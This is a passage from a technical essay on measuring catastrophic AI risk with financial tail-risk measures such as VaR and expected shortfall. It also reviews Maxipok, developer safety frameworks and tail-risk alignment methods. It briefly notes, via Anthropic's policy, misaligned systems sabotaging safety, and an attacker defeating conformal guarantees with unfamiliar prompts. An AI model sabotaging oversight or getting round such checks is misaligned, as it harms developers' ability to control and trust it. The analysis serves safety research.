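This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company tries many versions of a system and keeps the one with the lowest 99% VaR, it selects for low everyday losses but does not select against losses with a probability below 1%.

### Three deployments of the same strategy

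VaR can also violate subadditivity. Suppose a developer deploys strategy B in three places and the three systems fail independently. Each system has a 99% VaR of 10, so their VaRs sum to 30. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.195%. Because this is more than 1%, the 99% VaR of the three together is 1,000,020, the loss from one catastrophe and two ordinary outcomes.

With two deployments, the chance of a catastrophe is only about 0.8%, and the joint VaR is still 20. Adding a third deployment raises the joint VaR by a million. If the catastrophe is extinction and can happen only once, the joint VaR with three deployments is 1,000,000, which is only slightly lower.

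The joint figure is more sensible here, because the chance of catastrophe has almost tripled. The separate figure of 10 is misleading, and so is any procedure that assesses systems one at a time. Three reviewers could each approve one deployment based on its VaR, while a fourth who looked at all three together would be alarmed.

Daníelsson and colleagues give a similar example with two investments. Each has normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1, plus a 0.9% chance of an extra loss of 10. At the 99% level, each investment alone has a VaR of 3.1. A portfolio holding both has a VaR of 9.8, more than the sum of 6.2, because the chance that at least one suffers the extra loss is above 1%.

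They nevertheless defend VaR. Their main theorem shows that, for fat-tailed losses with a tail index above 1, VaR is subadditive at sufficiently high confidence levels, meaning that the VaR of the sum is no greater than the sum of the separate VaRs. The losses need not be independent, but they must meet a condition that rules out cases such as two losses that are always proportional in the tail. In the simplest case, two independent losses each exceed x with probability x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Each loss's VaR, the level it exceeds with a small probability p, is then p^(−1/a). A very large sum almost always comes from one large loss, so the sum exceeds a large x with a probability of about 2x^(−a). Its VaR is therefore about 2^(1/a) × p^(−1/a), while the separate VaRs add up to 2 × p^(−1/a). With a tail index of 2, the VaR of the sum is about 1.41 times the VaR of one loss, rather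 than twice it. When the index is below 1, the mean is infinite and the inequality reverses.

In an earlier version of the work, *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) went further, concluding that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications and that coherence alone is no reason to use a more complicated measure.

The later paper also tested stock returns, using 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 companies with 5,000 days of returns for each. The researchers read the VaR directly off the sorted returns and found no violations at the 99% level, 12 at 99.5% and 410 at 99.9%. They attribute such violations to how few observations there are in the extreme tail. At 99.9%, five days out of 5,000 determine the estimate. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and a tail index of 2, reading the 99% VaR off the data produced 926 violations in 100,000 trials. Fitting a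 power law to the 100 largest losses reduced that to 4.

For stocks this is a good answer to the complaint about subadditivity, but it's less reassuring for alignment, because a "sufficiently high" confidence level can be very high. In the example of the three deployments, VaR violates subadditivity at every confidence level from just above 98.805% up to 99.6%, and is subadditive beyond that. The level above which VaR is subadditive depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. The theorem also assumes that the tail continues smoothly. We can learn something about very bad days from a power law fitted to moderately bad ones, but we can't learn anything about B's catastrophe from its everyday loss of 10.

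### Fixing the loss instead of the probability

VaR measures how large the loss can be at a fixed probability, while a threshold rule measures how likely the loss is to exceed a fixed level x. The two are equivalent when used as limits, since VaR at level α is at most x exactly when the probability of exceeding x is at most 1 − α. But they rank strategies very differently. With x at 500,000, C has a zero chance of exceeding the threshold, A a 0.1% chance and B a 0.4% chance. Under the threshold rule, reducing the probability of catastrophe always improves a strategy's position, and nobody has to choose a confidence level.

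Aviation limits the probability of catastrophe with a design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. When catastrophes are all-or-nothing and equally large, ranking strategies by this probability is hard to improve on, because any other monotone, law-invariant measure will either rank two strategies in the same order or give them equal scores.

When strategies also have ordinary losses, a threshold rule works well only if those losses are small compared with the catastrophe's contribution to expected loss. A threshold rule ranks C above A, but choosing C lowers the expected loss from the catastrophe by only about 1,000 and raises everyday loss by 1,900, so A has the lower expected loss. If the loss from the catastrophe were more than about 1.9 million, both methods would rank all three strategies in the same order. A threshold rule therefore makes most sense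 when the catastrophe is so large that nobody would accept even a slight increase in its probability in exchange for better everyday performance.

Ranking strategies by the probability that losses exceed a threshold also requires their catastrophes to be about equally bad. If one in a hundred of A's catastrophes were a hundred times worse than the rest, A's probability of losing more than 500,000 would not change. With that threshold, a strategy certain to lose 400,000 would rank as perfectly safe, so the threshold has to be lower than any loss people would regard as a disaster.

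Finally, someone has to estimate the probability of failure. Navaie notes that a capable AI system has an effectively unlimited range of possible inputs and outputs, so no set of tests can establish the denominator of a failure rate. Navaie takes a weaker principle from aviation, that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and irreversible.

### Maxipok and its critics

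The best-known threshold rule for humanity as a whole is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, which he offered as a rule of thumb. Under this principle, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

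Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses an example to argue against Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In the example, small terrorist groups have gained access to biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government.

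The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript x for the action and b for doing nothing special. The change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's effect on existential risk, and the second is its effect on how good a surviving future is. If K_b is 1, the world government scores 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Maxipok uses only the first term. If the original risk had been 10%, the sum would have been +0.05 and maxipok would have given the right answer.

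Suppose the catastrophe in A and B is existential. Moving from B to A raises the probability of avoiding it only from 99.6% to 99.9%, so a fall of about 0.3% in the value of the surviving future would cancel the benefit. A strategy that made catastrophe slightly less likely by leaving one company or government in permanent control might well reduce that value by more.

Maxipok can still be right if futures fall into two groups, the very good and the nearly worthless, and no action can bring about anything in between. Forethought calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and considers three arguments for it:

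- **Convergence.** Any civilisation that survives and is good enough may gradually approach the best possible form. The paper replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments.
- **An upper limit on value.** If there is a fairly low limit on how good the future can be, most surviving civilisations may come close to it. But badness seems to have no such limit, since a world of suffering ten times as large seems many times worse. Futures could then range widely on the negative side.
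- **The extreme value of the best uses of resources.** If the best use of energy and matter is thousands of times better than almost any other, a future without it is worth comparatively little. The paper is undecided on this premise, but points out that different groups may divide the resources between them, and the value of the future would then depend on how much went to those who use them best.

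The last reply seems the strongest, because it does not depend on which theory of value is correct. The paper also addresses the objection that the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. It argues that advanced AI could enforce laws or institutions indefinitely, and that such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be compared with other rules people might realistically follow. They also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most ways of locking in a worse future leave less than a tenth of the future's potential value and so already count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on which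 values to lock in.

These replies make a reasonable case for maxipok as a basis for cooperation. They are less useful to a developer choosing between strategies with similar, small probabilities of catastrophe, because the second term can then easily be larger than the first.

### Do developers and regulators use numerical limits?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers express the risk they will tolerate as probability times severity per unit of time, for instance less than an X% chance of Y million dollars in damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, developers would set a maximum probability for a scenario described in words. The dollar example is a threshold rule, because it limits the probability of a given loss. A limit on probability times severity would instead cap expected loss, so it would allow a loss ten times as large if it were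 a tenth as likely.

The experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) also favoured quantitative risk modelling, which they described as best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. They recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative modelling fails.

Most developers specify capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that risk thresholds state an unacceptable likelihood or severity in numbers, while capability thresholds name abilities that could be dangerous without safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but a benchmark score is not a probability of catastrophe.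 In a comparison of frameworks, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one with three levels, "moderate", "high" and "critical". A model reaches "critical" when it can uniquely enable at least one complete catastrophic scenario.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The criteria come from earlier work by one of the assessors, so the low scores partly reflect the assessors' own demanding standard. Others can check the lack of measurable conditions more easily than the scores.

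Several developers have revised their frameworks since then. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains some numbers. For instance, a threshold is passed if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. But for misaligned systems, the policy calls for "a strong argument" from developers that sabotage by those systems will not permanently and "substantially" raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, and it gives no figure for "substantially". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

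Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, arguing that the overall risk depends on many developers. It does, and the three deployments of B show why assessing each deployment separately can mislead. But a numerical limit would be even more necessary for the total risk, since someone would have to divide it among the developers.

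Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimates may be qualitative, such as "unlikely" or "critical". They also promise to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, add a safety margin, and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. These provisions set no maximum probability, so a developer can follow them without stating what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

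## Can expected shortfall or another coherent measure do better?

Expected shortfall (ES) averages the whole tail, so it counts the catastrophe that VaR at 99% leaves out of strategy B's score. Catastrophes make up 40% of B's worst 1% of cases, and ordinary days make up the other 60%. B's ES is therefore 0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.6 × 10 = 400,006, compared with 100,090 for A and 20,000 for C. B drops from first place under VaR to last under ES.

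ES would also have shown the danger of the system that met the company's VaR limit by replacing C's frequent faults with a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000,000. That system's ES is 900,000, compared with 20,000 for C.

### Why averaging the tail works

Subadditivity is the hard part of Acerbi and Tasche's proof that ES is coherent. It holds because the average of X over the worst 1% of cases for the total loss X + Y cannot be higher than its average over its own worst 1%, and the same is true of Y. The ES of the total is therefore at most the ES of X plus the ES of Y. If the probability of a single loss value straddles the 1% cutoff, only the portion that falls within the worst 1% counts.

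Two independent deployments of B have a joint ES of 800,012, exactly twice the ES of one. Three independent deployments, the case in which VaR violated subadditivity, have a joint ES of about 1,004,800, which is less than the sum of their individual ES values, 1,200,018.

Ignoring the rule about jumps makes C look the most dangerous. The textbook shortcut averages all losses at or above VaR. B's 99% VaR is 10, and B never loses less than 10, so the shortcut averages over every case and gives B's ordinary mean of about 4,010. It gives about 1,100 for A and 20,000 for C. The shortcut can also violate subadditivity, as Acerbi and Tasche show with two bonds that each lose N with probability p and never default together. If the tail probability is larger than p but smaller than 2p, the shortcut gives Np for each bond and N for the pair, which is more than 2Np whenever p is below one half.

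ES also changes smoothly with the confidence level. B's VaR jumps from 10 to 1,000,000 as the level passes 99.6%, while its ES rises gradually and reaches 1,000,000 at that level.

### Finding ES by minimisation

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to calculate VaR and minimise ES at the same time. It rests on the formula

ES_α(X) = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / (1 − α) },

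where η is a trial threshold. For strategy A at 99%, the expression in braces gives:

- **η = 0:** 0 + 1,099.9/0.01 = 109,990
- **η = 100:** 100 + 999.9/0.01 = 100,090
- **η = 1,000:** 1,000 + 999/0.01 = 100,900

The minimum is at 100, which is A's VaR. Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(X > η)/(1 − α) from the second. This lowers the sum as long as P(X > η) is greater than 1 − α, so the best threshold is the point where the tail begins.

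A wrong guess at the threshold η can only overstate ES, so a designer can lower a single expression by adjusting the system and η together, without first working out which cases belong to the tail.

### Choosing the confidence level

| Confidence level | ES of A | ES of B | ES of C | Safest by ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the mean) | 1,100 | 4,010 | 2,000 | A |
| 90% | 10,099 | 40,010 | 20,000 | A |
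| 95% | 20,098 | 80,009 | 20,000 | C |
| 99% | 100,090 | 400,006 | 20,000 | C |
| 99.95% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | C |

A's ES overtakes C's at a level of about 94.98%. At 90%, the tail is a tenth of the distribution, so A's catastrophe counts for ten times as much as in the mean. C's loss does too, because its 10% chance exactly fills the tail. Above 90%, C's ES stops rising, while A's keeps growing until the level reaches 99.9%.

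The choice between the 90% and 99% levels is a value judgement that no experiment could settle. Two evaluators can agree on every probability and loss in the table and still disagree about A and C, because one minds a rare catastrophe more, relative to a common setback. An evaluator who picks 99% because banks have used it is also making a value judgement, without realising it.

Mixing ES with the mean doesn't remove the problem. If the score is a weighted average of expected loss and 99% ES, C overtakes A once ES has more than about 1.1% of the weight.

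### What ES adds for rare catastrophes

Consider an all-or-nothing catastrophe with a probability p no greater than 1 − α. The tail contains the whole catastrophe and otherwise only cases without loss, so

ES_α = pL/(1 − α).

Because the divisor is the same for every strategy, ES ranks such strategies exactly as expected loss does. At 99%, it multiplies every expected loss by 100.

Once the probability of catastrophe p exceeds 1 − α, every outcome in the tail is the catastrophe, so ES equals the full loss L. At the 99% level, a strategy with a 2% chance of extinction therefore has the same ES as one with a 50% chance. At 99.9%, strategies A and B have the same ES. A lower level would separate them again, but it would rank them in the same order as expected loss.

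Once ordinary losses are included, ES and expected loss can again differ, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a developer could halve A's chance of catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%, by accepting a higher ordinary loss. The change reduces expected loss only if the ordinary loss stays below about 600, but it reduces ES at 99% as long as the ordinary loss stays below about 52,700. Minimizing ES could therefore mean accepting a near-certain loss of almost 52,700 to avoid a 0.05% chance of losing 1,000,000. Someone might defend that trade when the catastrophe is extinction, but few people who choose a 99% level have it in mind.

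ES also does not account for how losses are spread within the tail. A 1% chance of losing 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 both have a 99% ES of 100,000. As with positive homogeneity, whether this is acceptable depends on whether the loss scale already reflects how much worse the larger loss is.

In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk under Market Stress*, Yamai and Yoshiba simulated asset returns in a crisis and found a related weakness, that both VaR and ES could underestimate the risk of fat-tailed securities with a high potential for large losses. They still prefer ES. In a companion article, *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (2)* (2002), they conclude that ES agrees with expected-utility maximisation under more lenient conditions than VaR does.

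### Putting more weight on worse cases

An evaluator who dislikes the equal weights inside the tail can choose others. A spectral risk measure has the form

ρ(X) = the integral of φ(u) × VaR_u(X) over u from 0 to 1,

where the weights φ(u) are non-negative and have a total of 1. ES at 99% has a weight of 100 on every u above 0.99 and zero elsewhere. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proves that a measure of this form is coherent exactly when the weights never fall as the cases get worse.

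A risk measure that takes a weighted average of losses, ranked by severity, is subadditive only if worse cases get at least as much weight as better ones. For example, suppose X loses 10 if a coin lands heads and Y loses 6 if it lands tails, with no loss otherwise. If the worse half of cases gets total weight v and the better half gets w, then X has risk 10v and Y has risk 6v. Their sum loses 10 on heads and 6 on tails, so its risk is 10v + 6w. Subadditivity requires this to be at most 16v, so w cannot be greater than v. VaR fails this test because it puts all its weight on one point and none on the worse cases beyond it.

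With weights φ(u) = n × u^(n−1), the measure is the expected value of the worst loss in n independent trials. For n = 2, this gives about 2,100 for A, 8,000 for B and 3,800 for C. A remains the safest up to n = 16, and C is safer than A from n = 17 on. Because the weights cover the whole distribution, the measure keeps rising with p and reaches L only when p is 1. It also responds to the spread of losses. With n = 100, a 1% chance of losing 100,000 scores about 63,400, and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000 scores about 95,200.

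Acerbi holds that purely financial arguments cannot determine which set of weights to use, and that the weights express the investor's own attitude to risk. In alignment, the choice of weights likewise depends on the evaluator's attitude to risk, and there are even fewer conventions to guide it.

Distortion measures allow any non-negative weights, so they include VaR as well as the spectral measures. For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, a distortion measure replaces the probability p with a distorted probability g(p), and the risk is g(p) × L. The Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing, is a coherent example. It converts each probability to a position on the normal curve, shifts it by a fixed number of standard deviations and converts it back. A shift of 0.7 turns 0.1% into 0.84%, 0.4% into 2.5% and 10% into 28%. Smaller probabilities are multiplied by more, which is enough to put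 C ahead of A.

### Expectiles and entropic measures

An expectile is a balance point between losses above it and losses below it. For a level τ, it is the number e that satisfies

τ × E[max(X − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(e − X, 0)].

At τ = 0.5, the expectile e is the mean. At τ = 0.99, each unit of loss above e counts 99 times as much as a unit below it. Expectiles are coherent when τ is at least 0.5, and they are appealing partly because forecasts of them are easier to check against data than forecasts of ES. For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, the 99% expectile is what the expected loss would be if the odds of catastrophe were 99 times as high. Like the expected worst of n trials, it takes a different value for each probability of catastrophe.

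Entropic VaR is a relative of the entropic measure whose ranking does not change with the unit of loss. It is defined as

EVaR_α(X) = the minimum over z > 0 of (1/z) log( E[e^(zX)] / (1 − α) ).

Entropic value at risk takes the entropic measure at every level of caution z, adds (1/z) log(1/(1 − α)) to each value, and keeps the lowest result. It is a coherent measure and is never below VaR or ES at the same confidence level α.

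In practice it is extremely cautious about rare catastrophes. At the 99% level, A scores about 748,300, as if its 0.1% chance of catastrophe were 75%. Even at the 10% level, A scores about 39,000 and C about 5,200. Both entropic measures are also infinite for any loss with a fat tail, whatever its tail index, because an exponential grows faster than any power of x shrinks.

The worst-case measure depends only on the worst possible outcome, so it cannot distinguish A from B. If every real strategy carries some chance of extinction, reducing that chance does not improve a strategy's score.

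| Measure | A | B | C | Safest | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES, 99% | 100,090 | 400,006 | 20,000 | C | Yes |
| Expected worst of 2 trials | 2,100 | 8,000 | 3,800 | A | Yes |
| Expected worst of 100 trials | 95,300 | 330,200 | 20,000 | C | Yes |
| Wang transform, shift 0.7 | 8,500 | 25,500 | 5,600 | C | Yes |
| Expectile, τ = 0.99 | 90,300 | 284,500 | 18,300 | C | Yes |
| Entropic, γ = 0.000001 | 1,820 | 6,860 | 2,020 | A | No |
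| Entropic VaR, 99% | 748,300 | 894,900 | 20,000 | C | Yes |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | C | Yes |

B never ranks ahead of A in this table, and no coherent, law-invariant measure could rank it ahead, because A's ES is no higher than B's at any confidence level and Acerbi and Tasche cite a theorem that every such measure can be built from ES. This is an improvement on VaR, but expected loss also ranks A and B correctly and is far simpler. The measures disagree only about A and C, whose ranking depends on how strongly each measure magnifies a small probability.

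### Tail measures in training and calibration

Several groups have begun to apply these measures to language and image models. The losses in their experiments are scores for single outputs, such as how toxic an answer is. A developer can discard a toxic answer and generate another, and none of the experiments involves an irreversible catastrophe.

Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison of whole distributions of harm scores. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims to make the trained model's harm scores lower than a reference model's at every quantile, a form of stochastic dominance.

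Exact dominance is hard to enforce, so RAD uses a softer condition. At each quantile u, it takes how far the new model's cost is below the reference model's, counting zero if the cost is higher, and multiplies this by a weight w(u). The weighted total must reach a target κ. If the new model is also no worse than the reference at any quantile, its spectral risk with weights w is lower by at least κ. Weights concentrated on the worst 10% of outputs give a bound on 90% ES, and equal weights give a bound on the mean.

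The proviso about being nowhere worse matters because the condition counts only improvements. With equal weights and a target of 10, a model that lowers its cost by 20 on 99% of quantiles and raises it by 10,000 on the worst 1% would score 19.8 and pass, although its average cost would rise by about 80. Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero over their training runs, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

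The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with three training runs per version. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before safety training and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with ES weights at the 90% level. It reached only 92% with equal weights and 88% with VaR weights, both below Safe RLHF, and those two versions also varied more between runs. The cost model used for scoring had also guided the training, which makes a high score easier to achieve.

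The ES-weighted model had a lower ES than the Safe RLHF model, but it had a higher average cost and won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. This is a smaller version of the choice between C and A, and the weights determined the outcome in both cases.

A second test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the ES-weighted model's answer less harmful in 28.6% of cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs. A version whose weights rose with the square of the quantile did better, by 30.4% to 20.7%. Tail weighting seems to help somewhat on unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence is limited to three runs of one small model.

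*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) leaves the trained model unchanged. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps, and the method steers those steps towards outputs with a low combination of mean cost and ES. The minimisation formula reduces the extra work to a search for one threshold η. This search can have several local minima when the steering also depends on η, so the method adds a quadratic term to fix this.

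On artificial data with a fat tail, ordinary steering towards a low average reduced the 80% ES from 8.38 to 1.34, and steering by ES reduced it to 1.02. The mean also fell, from 0.71 to 0.59, though Liang and Yu warn that ES steering does not guarantee this. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to try to make pictures of cats that compress well or look attractive. Among the worst fifth of pictures, the average compression score improved clearly, from −89.7 to −78.4, but the average aesthetic score hardly changed, from 5.52 to 5.53. Their guarantees assume that costs have a known upper limit, and their test on artificial data uses a bounded cost even though the data have a fat tail.

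A scoring model may also disagree with the people whose judgement it stands in for. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, correct for this without retraining anything. They generate many responses to each of a set of sample prompts, and collect a machine score and a human rating for every response. For each possible cutoff, they keep only the responses whose machine score is below it, record the worst remaining human rating for each prompt, and calculate the ES of those ratings across prompts. They then choose the loosest cutoff at which an upper confidence bound on that ES stays within a target. In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer.

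The method works with any distortion measure and makes no assumption about how good the machine scores are. Poor scores only mean that the system has to discard more responses. The method guarantees that the probability of ES meeting the target approaches a value of at least 95% as the number of rated prompts grows. This guarantee applies only if later prompts come from the same distribution as the rated ones, and an attacker would deliberately send prompts that don't.

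Chen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from the language model LLaMA 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to check it. ES stayed within the target at all three levels they tried (50%, 75% and 90%). However, the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the machine ratings came from a deliberately biased copy of it. The experiment is a fair test of the statistics, but it does not show how well the method works under real human disagreement.

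Rating a catastrophe in this way is impossible, so an evaluator would have to rely on a simulation or some other proxy. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, work out what a proxy can establish. Suppose the proxy may overstate the chance of staying below any given loss by up to ε, and write t for the tail size 1 − α. If ε is smaller than t, the true ES is at most

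(ε/t) × (the largest possible loss) + (1 − ε/t) × (the proxy's ES over its worst t − ε of cases).

Suppose a simulation reproduces strategy A's distribution, but its probabilities could be wrong by half a percentage point. The upper bound on the true 99% ES is then the average of the largest possible loss, 1,000,000, and the simulation's 99.5% ES, 200,080. This is about 600,000, six times the simulation's 99% ES. If the probabilities could be wrong by a full percentage point, the bound is 1,000,000, the same as the worst-case loss.

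## What happens when the tail is so fat that the average loss is infinite?

Strategies A, B and C each have a largest possible loss, so most measures give them finite scores at any confidence level. If losses have no upper limit, the tail can be so fat that the mean loss is infinite. ES is then also infinite, so it cannot rank two strategies that both have such a tail.

### Expected shortfall near a tail index of 1

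The Pareto distribution is the simplest fat tail. If the smallest possible loss is θ and the tail index is a, then P(X > x) = (θ/x)^a for every x above θ. Setting this probability equal to 1 − α gives VaR_α = θ(1 − α)^(−1/a). For a above 1, averaging VaR over all levels from α to 1 gives

ES_α = VaR_α × a/(a − 1).

ES is therefore twice VaR at a tail index of 2 and 11 times VaR at 1.1. At 1 or below, ES is infinite. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for indices above 2, and the same calculation works for any index above 1. According to *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019), the ratio of ES to VaR also approaches a/(a − 1) for other power-law tails with index a as the confidence level approaches 100%.

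Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, proves a closely related law: the average loss beyond a high threshold, divided by the threshold, tends to a constant as the threshold rises. With a tail index of 1.1, losses above a million average 11 million and losses above a billion average 11 billion, so preparing for a larger disaster does not make the disasters that exceed it any smaller relative to it.

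Small differences in the index also change the ratio a lot when the index is near 1. Lowering the index from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the ratio from 6 to 11, and few data sets are large enough to tell an index of 1.2 from one of 1.1.

### Why no other coherent measure avoids the problem

A law-invariant coherent measure ρ is never below the expected loss. If a loss X has n equally likely outcomes, shifting its values cyclically among them gives n versions with the same distribution. Law invariance implies that they all have the same risk, ρ(X). Their average equals E[X] in every outcome, so its risk is E[X]. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply that the risk of the average is at most the average of the risks, so E[X] ≤ ρ(X).

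Now let X be a nonnegative loss with an infinite mean, and cap it at c. By monotonicity, the risk of X is at least the risk of the capped loss, which is at least the capped loss's mean. That mean grows without limit as c grows, so ρ(X) is infinite.

A finite mean does not guarantee a finite risk either. *Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability* (Huang and Wang, 2024) shows that a law-invariant coherent measure is finite for every loss with a finite mean only if it never exceeds some fixed multiple of the mean for non-negative losses. ES at 99% meets this condition with a multiple of 100. A measure that replaces each probability p with its square root does not, because √p/p grows without limit as p shrinks. This measure is coherent but infinite for a Pareto loss with an index of 2 or below.

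| Measure | Finite for a Pareto loss if |
|---|---|
| VaR, chance of exceeding a threshold | always |
| Mean, ES, expectile, expected worst of n trials, Wang transform | a > 1 |
| Variance, semivariance, square-root distortion | a > 2 |
| Entropic measure, entropic VaR, worst case | never |

Giving up law invariance does not help. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, proves that no coherent measure is finite for all random losses if the model contains a continuously distributed quantity. The published proof uses functional analysis, but there is a more elementary argument.

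Suppose ρ is coherent and always finite. A certain loss of 1 has risk 1. Split the possible states of the world into two equally likely halves, and consider a loss of 1 that occurs only in the first half and another that occurs only in the second. By subadditivity, their risks add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a risk of at least 1/2. Split the half where that loss occurs in the same way, and continue. After n steps, this gives an event with probability 2^(−n), and a loss of 1 only in that event has a risk r_n of at least 2^(−n). Now define a loss that adds n/r_n for every event in the sequence that occurs. With probability 1 only finitely many of them occur, so the loss is finite. But it is at least n/r_n in the nth event, so its risk is at least n. This is true for every n, so the risk cannot be finite, which contradicts the assumption.

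Delbaen allows a risk of plus infinity, meaning that no amount of capital would make the position acceptable, but excludes minus infinity, which would let a firm withdraw as much capital as it liked. This makes sense for a supervisor, who can refuse a position, but is less useful to someone who must choose between two strategies that both score infinity. Stochastic dominance can still favour the strategy that fails less often, provided the two are otherwise alike.

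### Spreading risks can raise VaR

VaR stays finite, but for independent losses with a tail index below 1 it violates subadditivity at high confidence levels, and for Pareto losses at lower levels too. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) compares one Pareto loss with a weighted average of several independent losses that have the same distribution. If the tail index is 1 or below, the average is more likely than the single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum loss, so its VaR is higher at every confidence level.

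The case of two losses with an index of 1 and a minimum of 1 is short enough to prove here. Half of each loss, added together, comes to at least x whenever either loss is at least 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is more than 1/x for every x above 1. But 1/x is the chance that a single loss is at least x. For a lower index the effect is stronger. With an index of 0.5, one whole loss has a 99% VaR of 10,000, while half of each of two has a 99% VaR of almost 20,000. Their medians are 4 and about 7.5.

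Spreading the risk makes each loss smaller but more frequent, and with tails this fat the higher frequency matters more. The result also covers losses that occur only when a rare event triggers them, whether they share the same trigger or have different ones. If the mean is finite, the result can hold only in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal. Otherwise, ES would violate subadditivity. A later paper, *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), shows that spreading the risk more evenly makes the total loss stochastically larger.

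They also extend their result to bounded Pareto losses. The proof for two losses suggests why a cap need not remove the effect. If neither loss can exceed c, the argument still works for every x up to about c/2. Spreading helps only near the cap, because the average can reach c only if both losses do.

For alignment, the result applies to damage that a developer can divide, such as financial losses that several firms agree to share. Sharing them could make each firm more likely to go bankrupt. The result is little help in deciding whether to run two AI systems instead of one, because the damage may not be divided along with the work.

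### Could alignment failures have an infinite mean?

Nobody has a data set of alignment catastrophes, but some related losses have very fat tails. Chen and Wang collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. The estimates for nuclear accidents and cyber losses are between 0.6 and 0.7. Cost overruns in information technology projects can have an index of 1 or below, and casualties in pandemics and major earthquakes have an index below 1. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Six of eight types of operational loss at banks had an estimated index below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

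The cyber estimates are probably the most relevant, since an AI system that fails badly could spread through the same networks. The sizes of firms and cities give a more general reason to expect a fat tail. Chen and Wang report that these sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1. If the damage from a failure is proportional to the size of the organisation that relies on the system, the damage has the same index. If it grows with the square of that size, the index is about 0.5. Both relationships are guesses about how failures spread, and a catastrophe that always has the same size would have no tail index.

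Economists have had a similar debate about climate change, in which Martin Weitzman argued for what he called a "dismal theorem". *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) summarizes the theorem as holding that, under limited conditions on uncertainty and preferences, society's expected loss from rare, severe events is indefinitely large. Standard economic analysis no longer works under those conditions.

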